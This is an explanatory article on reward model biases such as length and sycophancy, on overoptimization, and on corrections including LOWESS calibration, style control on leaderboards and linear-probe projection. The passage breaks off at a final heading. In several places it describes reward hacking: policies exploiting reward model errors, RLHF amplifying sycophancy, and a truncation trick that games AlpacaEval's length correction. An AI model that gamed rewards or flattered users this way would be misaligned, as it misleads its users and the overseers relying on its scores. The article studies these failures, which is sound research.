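# Correcting reward model scores after training, and reward model ensembles, when the errors are shared

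## Reward models, their biases and overoptimization

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that estimates how good the answer is. Developers of language models use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. People, or other models in their place, compare a limited set of answers once, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. It then scores every answer produced during training or selection. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model that writes the answers is called the policy.

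A reward model's score only approximates the true reward, which is the quality it is meant to measure. Some answers score too high because they are long or because they agree with the user, and a policy trained to raise its score will produce more of them. The thorough fix is to collect better data and retrain the reward model. Developers can also correct the scores afterwards or combine several reward models, which takes fewer resources and leaves the original training unchanged. How well either method works depends on the kind of errors in the scores.

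### From preference pairs to a score

The training data are preference pairs. An annotator gets a prompt x with two answers and marks the better one, y⁺, against the other, y⁻. A typical reward model is itself a language model with one extra linear layer, which, as Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, describe, turns the network's last internal representation into a number r(x, y). No annotator ever supplies that number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links it to the choices:

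P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

over the pairs. A pair in which the winner leads by one point costs 0.31; if the winner trails by one point, the cost is 1.31.

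This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding any amount C(x) to the scores of all answers to a prompt x leaves it unchanged, and training does not determine C(x). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show in *Helping or Herding?* why this is a problem when combining reward models. Two models can fit the same pairs equally well while one scores the answers to some prompt at around 2 and the other at around 9, which makes the minimum or median of their scores meaningless. They add a small term to the loss, proportional to (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the scores for every prompt towards a common zero. With a single reward model, the constant is harmless as long as one compares answers to the same prompt.

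### Two ways of using the score

The simpler use is best-of-n. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score:

y_best = the answer among y₁, …, yₙ with the largest r(x, yₖ)

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged but changes the distribution of the answers that reach the user. Researchers usually measure this shift with the KL divergence, which is the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and old probabilities. Much of the literature gives its value as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is only an upper bound. For instance, if a policy has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the divergence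 cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, for any n. The expression is close to exact when no single answer is likely, which is usually the case for long texts.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Starting from an initial policy π₀, training searches for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where λ sets the price of moving away from the start. Without the second term the policy could drift into any text that happens to score well. The objective has an exact solution,

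π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

and practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the policy in small steps, approximate it. The free constant C(x) drops out here too, since it multiplies every answer to a prompt by the same factor.

Both methods thus reweight the answers that the initial policy already gives, in favour of those with high scores. Whatever else those answers have in common comes along. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put this in a formula. Let g(x, y) measure some feature of an answer. Under weak optimization the average of g changes by approximately

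Cov(g, r) / λ

with the covariance taken over the initial policy's own answers. The feature need not cause the high score; it only has to occur more often among high-scoring answers. The authors' own case is sycophancy, agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed, which grows in this way when annotators tend to favour answers that agree with them. The algebra is the same for length.

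### How a reward model picks up length

In many preference datasets, the longer answer wins somewhat more often than the shorter one. This can be reasonable, since a longer answer may contain more information. But length is also easy for a network to detect, and a network that scores only by length will still predict a fair share of the choices. Length is a spurious feature when padding raises an answer's score without improving the answer.

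Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied how much of the gain in reward from RLHF came from length. They trained policies from 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data: WebGPT, with human judgements of long answers to questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with synthetic dialogue preferences. They sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens (word pieces) wide and measured the improvement in reward within each bin. They then ran PPO again, replacing the learned reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when the answer has a target length L. As a last comparison, they took the longest of eight answers from the starting policy.

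| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

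On this measure, a reward based only on length reproduced almost all of the gain. However, the judges were OpenAI models prompted to act as annotators, and they may favour long answers. Answer length also does not fully explain the wins. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length-only reward wrote answers of 118 tokens, about half as long as those of standard PPO, and still won nearly as often, while picking the longest of eight answers did not help. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is the reason. Repetitive filler would take the policy far from its starting point, so the policy can add length with a smaller penalty by writing something more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, but barely changed on Stack.

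The labels favor longer answers only slightly, which does not by itself explain the strength of the bias. Of the three datasets, WebGPT had the labels that favored longer answers least, but the reward model trained on it had the strongest correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score difference within each training pair during training and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs. The pairs with a large difference were mainly those in which the longer answer was preferred, and most of the confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter one was preferred. The reward models seem to have learned mostly from a minority of easy examples.

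Balancing the preference data to remove its length bias had mixed results. On Stack, it brought the correlation between length and reward close to zero, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance at predicting preferences (52.6%, down from 61.5%), and on RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. A flat penalty on length during PPO kept training from converging on two of the three datasets. These figures come from small models and preference data from 2023, so the length bias of current reward models has to be measured separately.

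### Overoptimization

A biased reward model can still be useful early in optimization, but past some point its score keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking when the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Measuring it requires the true reward at many levels of optimization, and collecting that many human labels is very expensive.

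Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the cost by replacing the humans. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true reward; they called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as the winner, and on these labels the authors trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and let the gold model score the results. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, two curves fitted the gold score R:

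best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain per unit of distance, and β how fast that gain erodes. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, before the experiment was run up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The curve still held there, so it correctly predicted results beyond the data used to choose it.

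β fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew larger. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons hardly improved on chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence cannot be used to compare the two methods.

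The downturn in the curves tells us something about the errors. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score would then select partly for noise, and only the fraction

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

of each gain in the proxy score would be real. Progress would be slower than it looked, but the gold score would never fall. It did fall, so the errors must be of another kind, or at least not only of this kind. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and their illustration is length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will go on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. This is their reading of the curves, not something they tested separately.

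These results are from 2022 and used GPT-3 models, and later work has confirmed the pattern more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent overoptimization in methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, at three sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and n up to 8,192. The highest gold score a proxy could deliver grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further gain requires multiplying the data. They fitted only the height of this peak and did not refit the two curves.

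Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their gold scores come from a model rather than a person, and that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble human judges. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) instead used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They derived a gain of A√KL + B·KL for weak optimization, which has the same form as the best-of-n curve when B is negative. This formula predicted the ratings of held-out items better than simpler rules did, but they checked it only up to a KL divergence of 0.1. No comparable curve from human ratings exists for the optimization strengths at which Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

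### Shared and individual error

With several reward models one can ask which errors they have in common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a decomposition that serves for everything that follows. For reward model number j, with all scores on a common scale,

rⱼ(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x, y) + uⱼ(x, y)

Here q is the true reward, the shared error c is the part of the error on an answer that all the models have in common, and the individual error uⱼ is the part specific to model j. The full version also has an offset for each prompt, which corresponds to the free constant of the Bradley-Terry model and cannot affect which answer scores highest. The shared error differs from answer to answer, so it can change which one scores highest.

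Eisenstein and colleagues show real examples of individual and shared error. In the first, one reward model gave a high score to an off-topic reply that others trained on the same data marked down. In the second, all the models scored a wordy reply that missed the question as good. A bias towards length can contribute to both kinds of error, since every model may reward length to some degree and some may reward it more than others.

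Post-hoc calibration estimates how much a named feature adds to the score, for instance by regressing the score on length, and subtracts that amount, whether it belongs to c or to uⱼ. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for instance by taking their mean or minimum. The individual errors then tend to cancel, even if nobody has named them.

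## The case for subtracting a known bias from the scores

Developers often notice a bias only after training, for instance when the policy's answers keep getting longer. Huang and colleagues argue that post-hoc calibration can remove the bias using the scores alone, provided the developer can name and measure the feature involved. Their method corrected about 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor. It needs no preference labels or access to the reward model's weights, so it also works on the judgements of a commercial model that outsiders can only query.

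They start from an additive model of the score,

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(ℓ)

where ℓ is the length of the answer in characters, b(ℓ) is the bonus for that length, and r* is the score without the bonus. Any other errors of the reward model stay in r*. Since only differences between scores matter, the quantity to estimate is b(ℓ₁) − b(ℓ₂), the part of the margin between two answers that comes from their lengths.

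### A fixed penalty and its limits

The simplest estimate is a fixed price per character. Huang and colleagues took a coefficient from earlier work and used it as a baseline:

corrected score = r(x, y) − 0.001 · ℓ

An answer that is 1,000 characters longer than its rival loses one point relative to it.

The right coefficient depends on the reward model, because reward models score on different scales. A one-point deduction for length changes few rankings when the answers to a prompt typically differ by ten points, but when they differ by a tenth of a point, the shortest answer nearly always scores highest. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank language models, the penalty did not improve the results of Eurus-RM-7b and worsened those of internlm2-7b-reward. Some reward models also already favour short answers, and a penalty strengthens that preference.

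The right coefficient also depends on how much the answers differ in length. In RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, 60% of the pairs differ by less than 600 characters, so the penalty shifts their margins by less than 0.6 points. In AlpacaEval, which compares answers from many language models, fewer than 40% of the pairs are that close in length, and the same coefficient has a much larger effect. A developer could tune the coefficient for each reward model and dataset, but that would require labelled comparisons, and much of the appeal of subtracting the bias was that it needed no new labels.

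### Estimating the bias from the scores

Huang and colleagues instead derive the price of length from the scores. For an answer of length ℓ, they take all the scored answers whose length lies within some distance d of ℓ, whatever the prompt, and average their scores. The difference between two such averages is the margin to expect from the lengths alone. The corrected margin is

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [average score near ℓ₁ − average score near ℓ₂]

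Suppose that answers of around 500 characters score 2.0 on average, and those of around 1,500 characters score 2.9. On one prompt, a 500-character answer scores 2.4 and a 1,500-character answer scores 2.8, so the raw margin favours the long answer by 0.4. Subtracting the average score for each length leaves the short answer at 0.4 and the long one at −0.1, so the corrected margin favours the short answer by 0.5. The correction lowers the predicted chance that the long answer is better from 60% to 38%.

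The fixed penalty would give nearly the same result here, putting the short answer ahead by 0.6. If every score were multiplied by ten, the long answer's raw lead would be 4 points and the penalty would still subtract only 1, leaving the long answer ahead by 3. The local averages would also grow tenfold, so the local correction would put the short answer ahead by 5, the same result as before on the new scale.

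Choosing d is difficult. A wide window mixes answers with quite different length bonuses, and a narrow one may hold so few answers that a few unusual scores determine the average. Huang and colleagues chose d by intuition, setting it to the average length difference between the two answers in a pair, and left a pair uncorrected if fewer than ten answers fell within the window. A plain average can also be biased at the ends of the length range. Nearly all the neighbours of a very short answer are longer, so if the bonus rises with length, the average overstates the bonus for that answer.

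Their preferred method, locally weighted regression, handles both problems better. They use a robust version called LOWESS (locally estimated scatterplot smoothing), available in standard statistics software. Its main setting is the bandwidth f, the fraction of the n scored answers that counts as the neighbourhood of a given length. With f = 1/3 and 300,000 answers, each neighbourhood holds the 100,000 answers closest in length, so it spans a narrow range of lengths where answers are plentiful and a wide range where they are scarce. Within it, each answer gets the weight

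w = (1 − (distance / largest distance in the neighbourhood)³)³

where distance means the difference in length. An answer of exactly the right length has weight 1, one halfway to the edge has weight 0.67, and one at the edge has weight 0. LOWESS then fits a straight line of score against length by weighted least squares and reads off its value at ℓ. Because the line can slope, the bonus may rise or fall within the neighbourhood.

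The robust part deals with outliers. After the first fit, LOWESS computes each score's distance from the curve and sets s to the median of these distances. It then multiplies the weight of an answer at distance Δ by (1 − (Δ / 6s)²)², or by zero if Δ exceeds 6s, and fits the lines again. An answer at three times the median distance keeps 56% of its weight. Three such rounds keep a few extremely good or bad answers from bending the curve much. The corrected score is the raw score minus the height of the curve at the answer's length.

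Huang and colleagues used a bandwidth of 1/3 for their two large datasets and 0.9 for RewardBench, where some lengths are rare. The choice made little difference on average, with the mean gain on RewardBench staying between 2.68 and 2.96 points for bandwidths from 0.1 to 1. Wider bandwidths reduced both the largest gains and the largest losses of individual reward models, so a wide one is safer when nobody can check the result.

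### Three assumptions

Whether the curve really measures the length bonus depends on an assumption about quality. Averaging the additive model over all pairs with lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ gives

E[margin in r | ℓ₁, ℓ₂] = E[margin in r* | ℓ₁, ℓ₂] + b(ℓ₁) − b(ℓ₂)

The method estimates the left-hand side from the scores and treats all of it as length bonus, which is correct only if the first term on the right is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the expected true margin is zero at any pair of lengths. An individual long answer may be better or worse than a short one, but long and short answers must be equally good on average over the whole dataset. If good answers tend to be longer, the correction also takes away credit they deserve.

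The other two assumptions make it possible to estimate the curve. The data must be dense, with enough scored answers near every length that occurs. And the bias must vary slowly, so that answers of similar length get similar bonuses. Formally, there is a constant K such that

|b(ℓ₁) − b(ℓ₂)| < K · |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|

for nearby lengths. It follows that averaging over a window of half-width d misjudges the bonus by at most K·d, apart from noise. A reward model that suddenly marked answers down once they passed 2,000 characters would violate this assumption, and LOWESS would smooth the jump into a slope. Both assumptions are easy to check by plotting scores against lengths. The zero-margin assumption is not, because checking it requires the true reward.

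Using one curve for all prompts creates another problem. Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, and these constants do not cancel when scores are averaged over answers to different prompts. If prompts that call for long answers happen to have high constants, the curve will count part of the difference in constants as a length bonus. This is also a practical concern, since Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested the method in *Reward Bias Substitution* and found that it nearly removed the correlation between length and score across prompts but not among answers to the same prompt.

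Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-margin assumption can fail for particular kinds of prompt, such as requests to be as concise as possible. Their remedy is a constant k that sets the strength of the correction:

corrected margin = raw margin − k · expected margin

With k = 0 the scores stay as they are, and k = 1 removes the whole estimated bonus. Someone who knows that length is partly a merit in a given application can choose a value in between. The choice can have a large effect on answer length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) applied a length correction to a scorer that favoured short answers. The policy's answers became 35% shorter without the correction and 34% longer with it at full strength.

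### Accuracy on RewardBench

RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's overall result is its average accuracy in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Huang and colleagues took the published scores of 33 reward models, all those with available scores and better-than-chance accuracy in August 2024, and corrected them using the same settings throughout. LOWESS raised the overall result by 2.93 points on average. Subtracting the fixed penalty before applying LOWESS gave the largest mean gain, 3.11 points. It is not clear why the extra step helps, because LOWESS fits local straight lines and so ought to account for any linear penalty subtracted beforehand.

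LOWESS lowered the results of only five reward models, and the combined variant lowered those of only four, by about one point in the worst case. Strong reward models also gained, and after the combined correction nine of them were more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge. LOWESS reversed few preferences of reward models whose scores correlated weakly with length, and more as the correlation grew. Models with a strong preference for length tended to gain the most.

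However, the shorter answer is the right one 60% of the time on RewardBench overall, and 90% of the time in its hard chat category. The true margin between long and short answers is therefore not zero on this benchmark, and part of the gain may come from choosing short answers more often. Huang and colleagues found the highest average gain at k = 1.4, where the correction goes beyond removing the correlation and makes the scores favour short answers. The gains would presumably have been smaller, or even losses, on a benchmark where the longer answer was usually right.

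They also found that the corrections weakened the rank correlation between length and score. Its absolute value, averaged over the 33 models, was 0.293 for the raw scores. The fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.209, while local averaging reduced it to 0.039 and LOWESS to 0.023.

The last figure, a correlation of 0.023, shows that the curve fits well but not how large the correlation would be on new answers. Huang and colleagues fitted the regression on the same 5,970 scored answers that they then corrected, and subtracting a fitted curve from the data behind it leaves very little trend almost by construction. The accuracy figures are better evidence, since the regression does not use information about which answer in a pair is right. Fitting and correcting on the same batch also makes an answer's corrected score depend on the other answers in the batch. This causes no difficulty when all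 the answers exist before the correction starts, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates new answers at every step, so the developer has to decide when to refit the curve. Small batches can work, since Huang and colleagues still saw gains with only a few hundred scored answers.

The approach carries over to other countable features. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Markdown formatting, replacing length with the number of headers, lists and bold phrases in the answer. Correcting with LOWESS then gained 1.86 points on average, and correcting with local averaging gained 1.81. Correcting for length and formatting together gained 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. The researchers suspect this is partly because the two features overlap, as long answers tend to have more formatting and the method does not account for this.

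Results were weaker for scores derived from direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the amount by which training raised an answer's probability can serve as its score. On 46 DPO models, LOWESS gained 1.60 points on average. The fixed penalty had no effect on most of them because their scores are very large. Local averaging helped most of them but lowered the accuracy of at least one, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, from 71.5 to 49.9, which is no better than guessing.

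### Ranking language models and training a policy

The second experiment used reward models to rank language models. AlpacaEval has published the answers of 184 language models to the same 805 instructions. Huang and colleagues chose eight reward models with a strong length bias and scored every answer with each. For each instruction, they converted the difference between a language model's score and a fixed baseline model's score into a probability of winning. They averaged these probabilities to get each language model's win rate, and ranked the language models by it. They then compared these rankings with AlpacaEval's own, in which GPT-4 is the judge and a formula adjusts for length, and with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models.

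After the correction, the rankings generally agreed better with both AlpacaEval's and Arena's. With LOWESS or local averaging, the best reward models reached a rank correlation of 0.975 with an early 2024 edition of the Arena ranking and 0.951 with the larger August 2024 edition. The agreement with Arena is more informative because its basic ranking comes from human votes and has no length adjustment. AlpacaEval's ranking already includes one, so any reasonable length correction should bring a reward model's ranking closer to it.

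Huang and colleagues also tested how easily a language model could improve its win rate by changing its style. They asked five language models to answer normally, in as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible, then computed how much the win rate varied across the three versions, relative to the win rate itself. With LOWESS, this variation was between 9% and 12% for all eight reward models. With the fixed penalty, it ranged from 12% to 38% and was highest for Eurus-RM-7b, which again shows that one coefficient fits several score scales badly.

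In the third experiment, Huang and colleagues used reward model scores to train policies with DPO. Each policy had written five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair for training. Huang and colleagues tested every combination of two policies and two reward models, with both raw and corrected scores. They measured quality by the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often GPT-4 would prefer the policy's answers to a baseline model's if both were equally long.

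| Policy and reward model | Win rate, raw scores | Win rate, corrected scores | Mean length in characters, raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 → 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B with GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 → 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B with FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 → 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B with GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 → 1,780 |

The correction raised the win rate by about 9.5 percentage points for Llama and 7 for Gemma, and made the answers 15% to 24% shorter. The win rate climbed fairly steadily as the strength k rose from 0 to 1, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The fixed penalty was a strong baseline because all five answers to a prompt came from the same policy, about 80% of pairs differed by less than 600 characters, and a coefficient of 0.001 happened to suit both reward models.

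These results matter most to the case because they show that corrected scores can train a better policy, not just do better on a benchmark. But they depend on a GPT-4 judge and a measure that also corrects for length, so both the training and the test assume that length deserves no credit. Eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following provide a partial check, since most of their questions have definite answers. DPO on raw scores lowered the average result on these benchmarks, in the worst case from 63.7 to 55.3 for Gemma with FsfairX. Training on corrected scores made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. The policy was also trained for only one round, on answers written in advance, so it could not try new answers during training that might exploit weaknesses in the corrected scores.

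### The same correction on leaderboards

Researchers who rank language models had met the same problem and used much the same solution a few months earlier. AlpacaEval's original win rate was the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, preferred a model's answers to those of a baseline, and it was easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model's answers under different prompts with its own standard answers, against which its win rate is 50% by definition. The win rate rose to 64.3% when they asked the model for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

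To correct for this, they asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. For each language model, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences,

P(model beats baseline | x) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δℓ / s) + ψ · hₓ)

where θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, Δℓ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and hₓ is the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficients φ and ψ describe how strongly length and difficulty affect the result for this model. The function tanh levels off, so that an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

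With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two instructions. Across all the models that Dubois and colleagues tested this way, the relative variation between the concise, normal and detailed versions fell from 25% to 10%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with so few models the increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Commercial models, which tended to write shorter answers, moved up the ranking, and several open models trained with reward models moved down.

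The separate term θ makes this regression less likely than LOWESS on pooled scores to count quality as length bias. If one language model writes long answers that are also good, θ can account for their quality, while φ describes the effect of length among that model's own answers. LOWESS would attribute the whole difference in scores to length. But the regression requires data on which language model wrote each answer and which instruction it responds to, and Huang and colleagues point out that this information is not available when correcting reward scores in general.

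Even so, the correction can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the truncated answers' losses to their length and estimated a win rate of 25.9%, when the actual rate was 3.7%. Penalizing large values of φ during fitting lowered the estimate to 12.2%, still more than three times the actual rate. The paper's validation covers the models on the March 2024 leaderboard, and both judge and baseline are versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so it provides little evidence of how well the adjustment works for 2026 language models.

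Chatbot Arena adopted the idea in August 2024 under the name style control. Arena ranks language models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one the strength that best explains the votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold phrases. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so 20 versus 40 tokens counts as a much larger difference (0.33) than 500 versus 520 (0.02). Each language model's strength then describes how often people would prefer its answers if both answers had the same style.

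Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose considerably. Li and colleagues caution that they only observed votes and did not vary the style of otherwise identical answers, so any quality that correlates with length would distort the estimate. Their example is step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better.

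Style control has since become a normal part of such rankings. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which tracks the leaderboard, the style-controlled ranking was the default view for text in late October 2026. The operators also tried adding emoji and emotional tone as features in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a style-control step for a competing leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site used the same technique against two biases unrelated to style. In battles that began as ordinary chats, users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias. Since August 2025, however, the leaderboard for models that search the web has used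 the plain Bradley-Terry ranking by default, because the operators found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat.

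## The case for removing a bias inside the trained reward model

A regression on length works because a program can count characters. Sycophancy and confidence are hard to measure by counting, because sycophancy depends on what the user said and whether the user was right, and an answer can express doubt in many different words. But a reward model that favours confident answers must represent confidence somewhere in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Several groups have tried to find such signals and remove them before they affect the score. This requires access to the network's weights, which the regression did not need, and usually examples of the bias.

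### Removing one direction

The last layer of a typical reward model, the reward head, turns an activation vector h into a score:

r = w · h + b

Here w is a vector of weights and b a constant. Suppose that answers with some feature differ from answers without it mainly along one direction in the space of activations, and let p be a vector of length 1 in that direction. The product p · h then measures how strongly the feature is present, and subtracting that component gives a corrected activation:

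h′ = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1 this is a projection, which removes the entire component of h along p. The score changes by −α (p · h)(w · p), where w · p is the number of points the head adds per unit of the feature. If the reward model penalizes the feature, w · p is negative and the correction raises the score. A projection can therefore correct a bias in either direction, whereas the fixed length penalty strengthened the bias of reward models that already favoured short answers. Replacing the weights w with w − α (w · p) p has the same effect, so a developer can store the correction in the head.

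A projection also removes any information about quality that lies along p. Suppose the head's weights point exactly in the direction in which good answers differ from bad ones, at an angle θ to p. After a full projection, the same improvement in quality raises the score by sin²θ times as much as before. This effect is unchanged if the two directions are at right angles, halved at 45°, and reduced by three quarters at 30°.

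### Finding the direction with a linear probe

A linear probe is a direction, or a simple classifier based on one, that separates activations with some property from activations without it. To find such a direction, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activation of examples without a feature from the average of examples with it, then scaled the difference to length 1 (*One Bias After Another*). They used the activation at the answer's last token, just before the head, and about 500 examples from most datasets. They tested four recent reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa.

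The length experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose answers a program can check. Each problem had three solutions: a correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one (184), and a padded version of the correct one (477). The probe was the difference between the padded and the short correct solutions. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

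| Reward model | Short correct solution beats wrong one, before → after | Padded correct solution beats wrong one, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

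Only DeBERTa gave padded solutions higher scores. Its 83.7% accuracy came from length alone, and without it the model was no more accurate than chance. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, scored padded solutions lower. The projection closed most of the gap for three of them, but the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

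The same method worked on a feature that is harder to count. Fein and colleagues compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with the same answers stated directly. Before the correction, hedging a correct answer reduced how often it outscored a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Afterwards the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the reward model. The correction also removed some of the useful preference for stating correct answers directly. On the GSM8K questions that Skywork-Llama-8B ranked correctly, it had always scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one, but after the correction it did so only 60% of the time.

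They also compared the probe with locally weighted regression (LOWESS) in best-of-64 selection. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval instructions, and both corrections were fitted on 293 other instructions. LOWESS reduced the average correlation between length and score across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, ignoring signs. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation was 0.10 with raw scores, 0.12 with LOWESS and 0.04 with the probe.

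The effect on the selected answers was small. The length-controlled win rate against selections made with raw scores averaged 51.1% for the probe and 49.7% for LOWESS. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the probe's win rate was only 46.2%. On GSM8K, the probe raised the share of correct selections from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the share changed by no more than 0.2 points for any other reward model.

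Fein and colleagues built a new probe for the AlpacaEval instructions rather than reusing the maths probe. They used the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt, without holding quality constant. If the longer answers were also better, that probe removed some credit for quality, much as LOWESS does when its zero-margin assumption fails.

To check general ability, they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length probe, and by the same amount with the length, position and uncertainty probes combined. They call this non-inferior, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

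### When quality lies along the same direction

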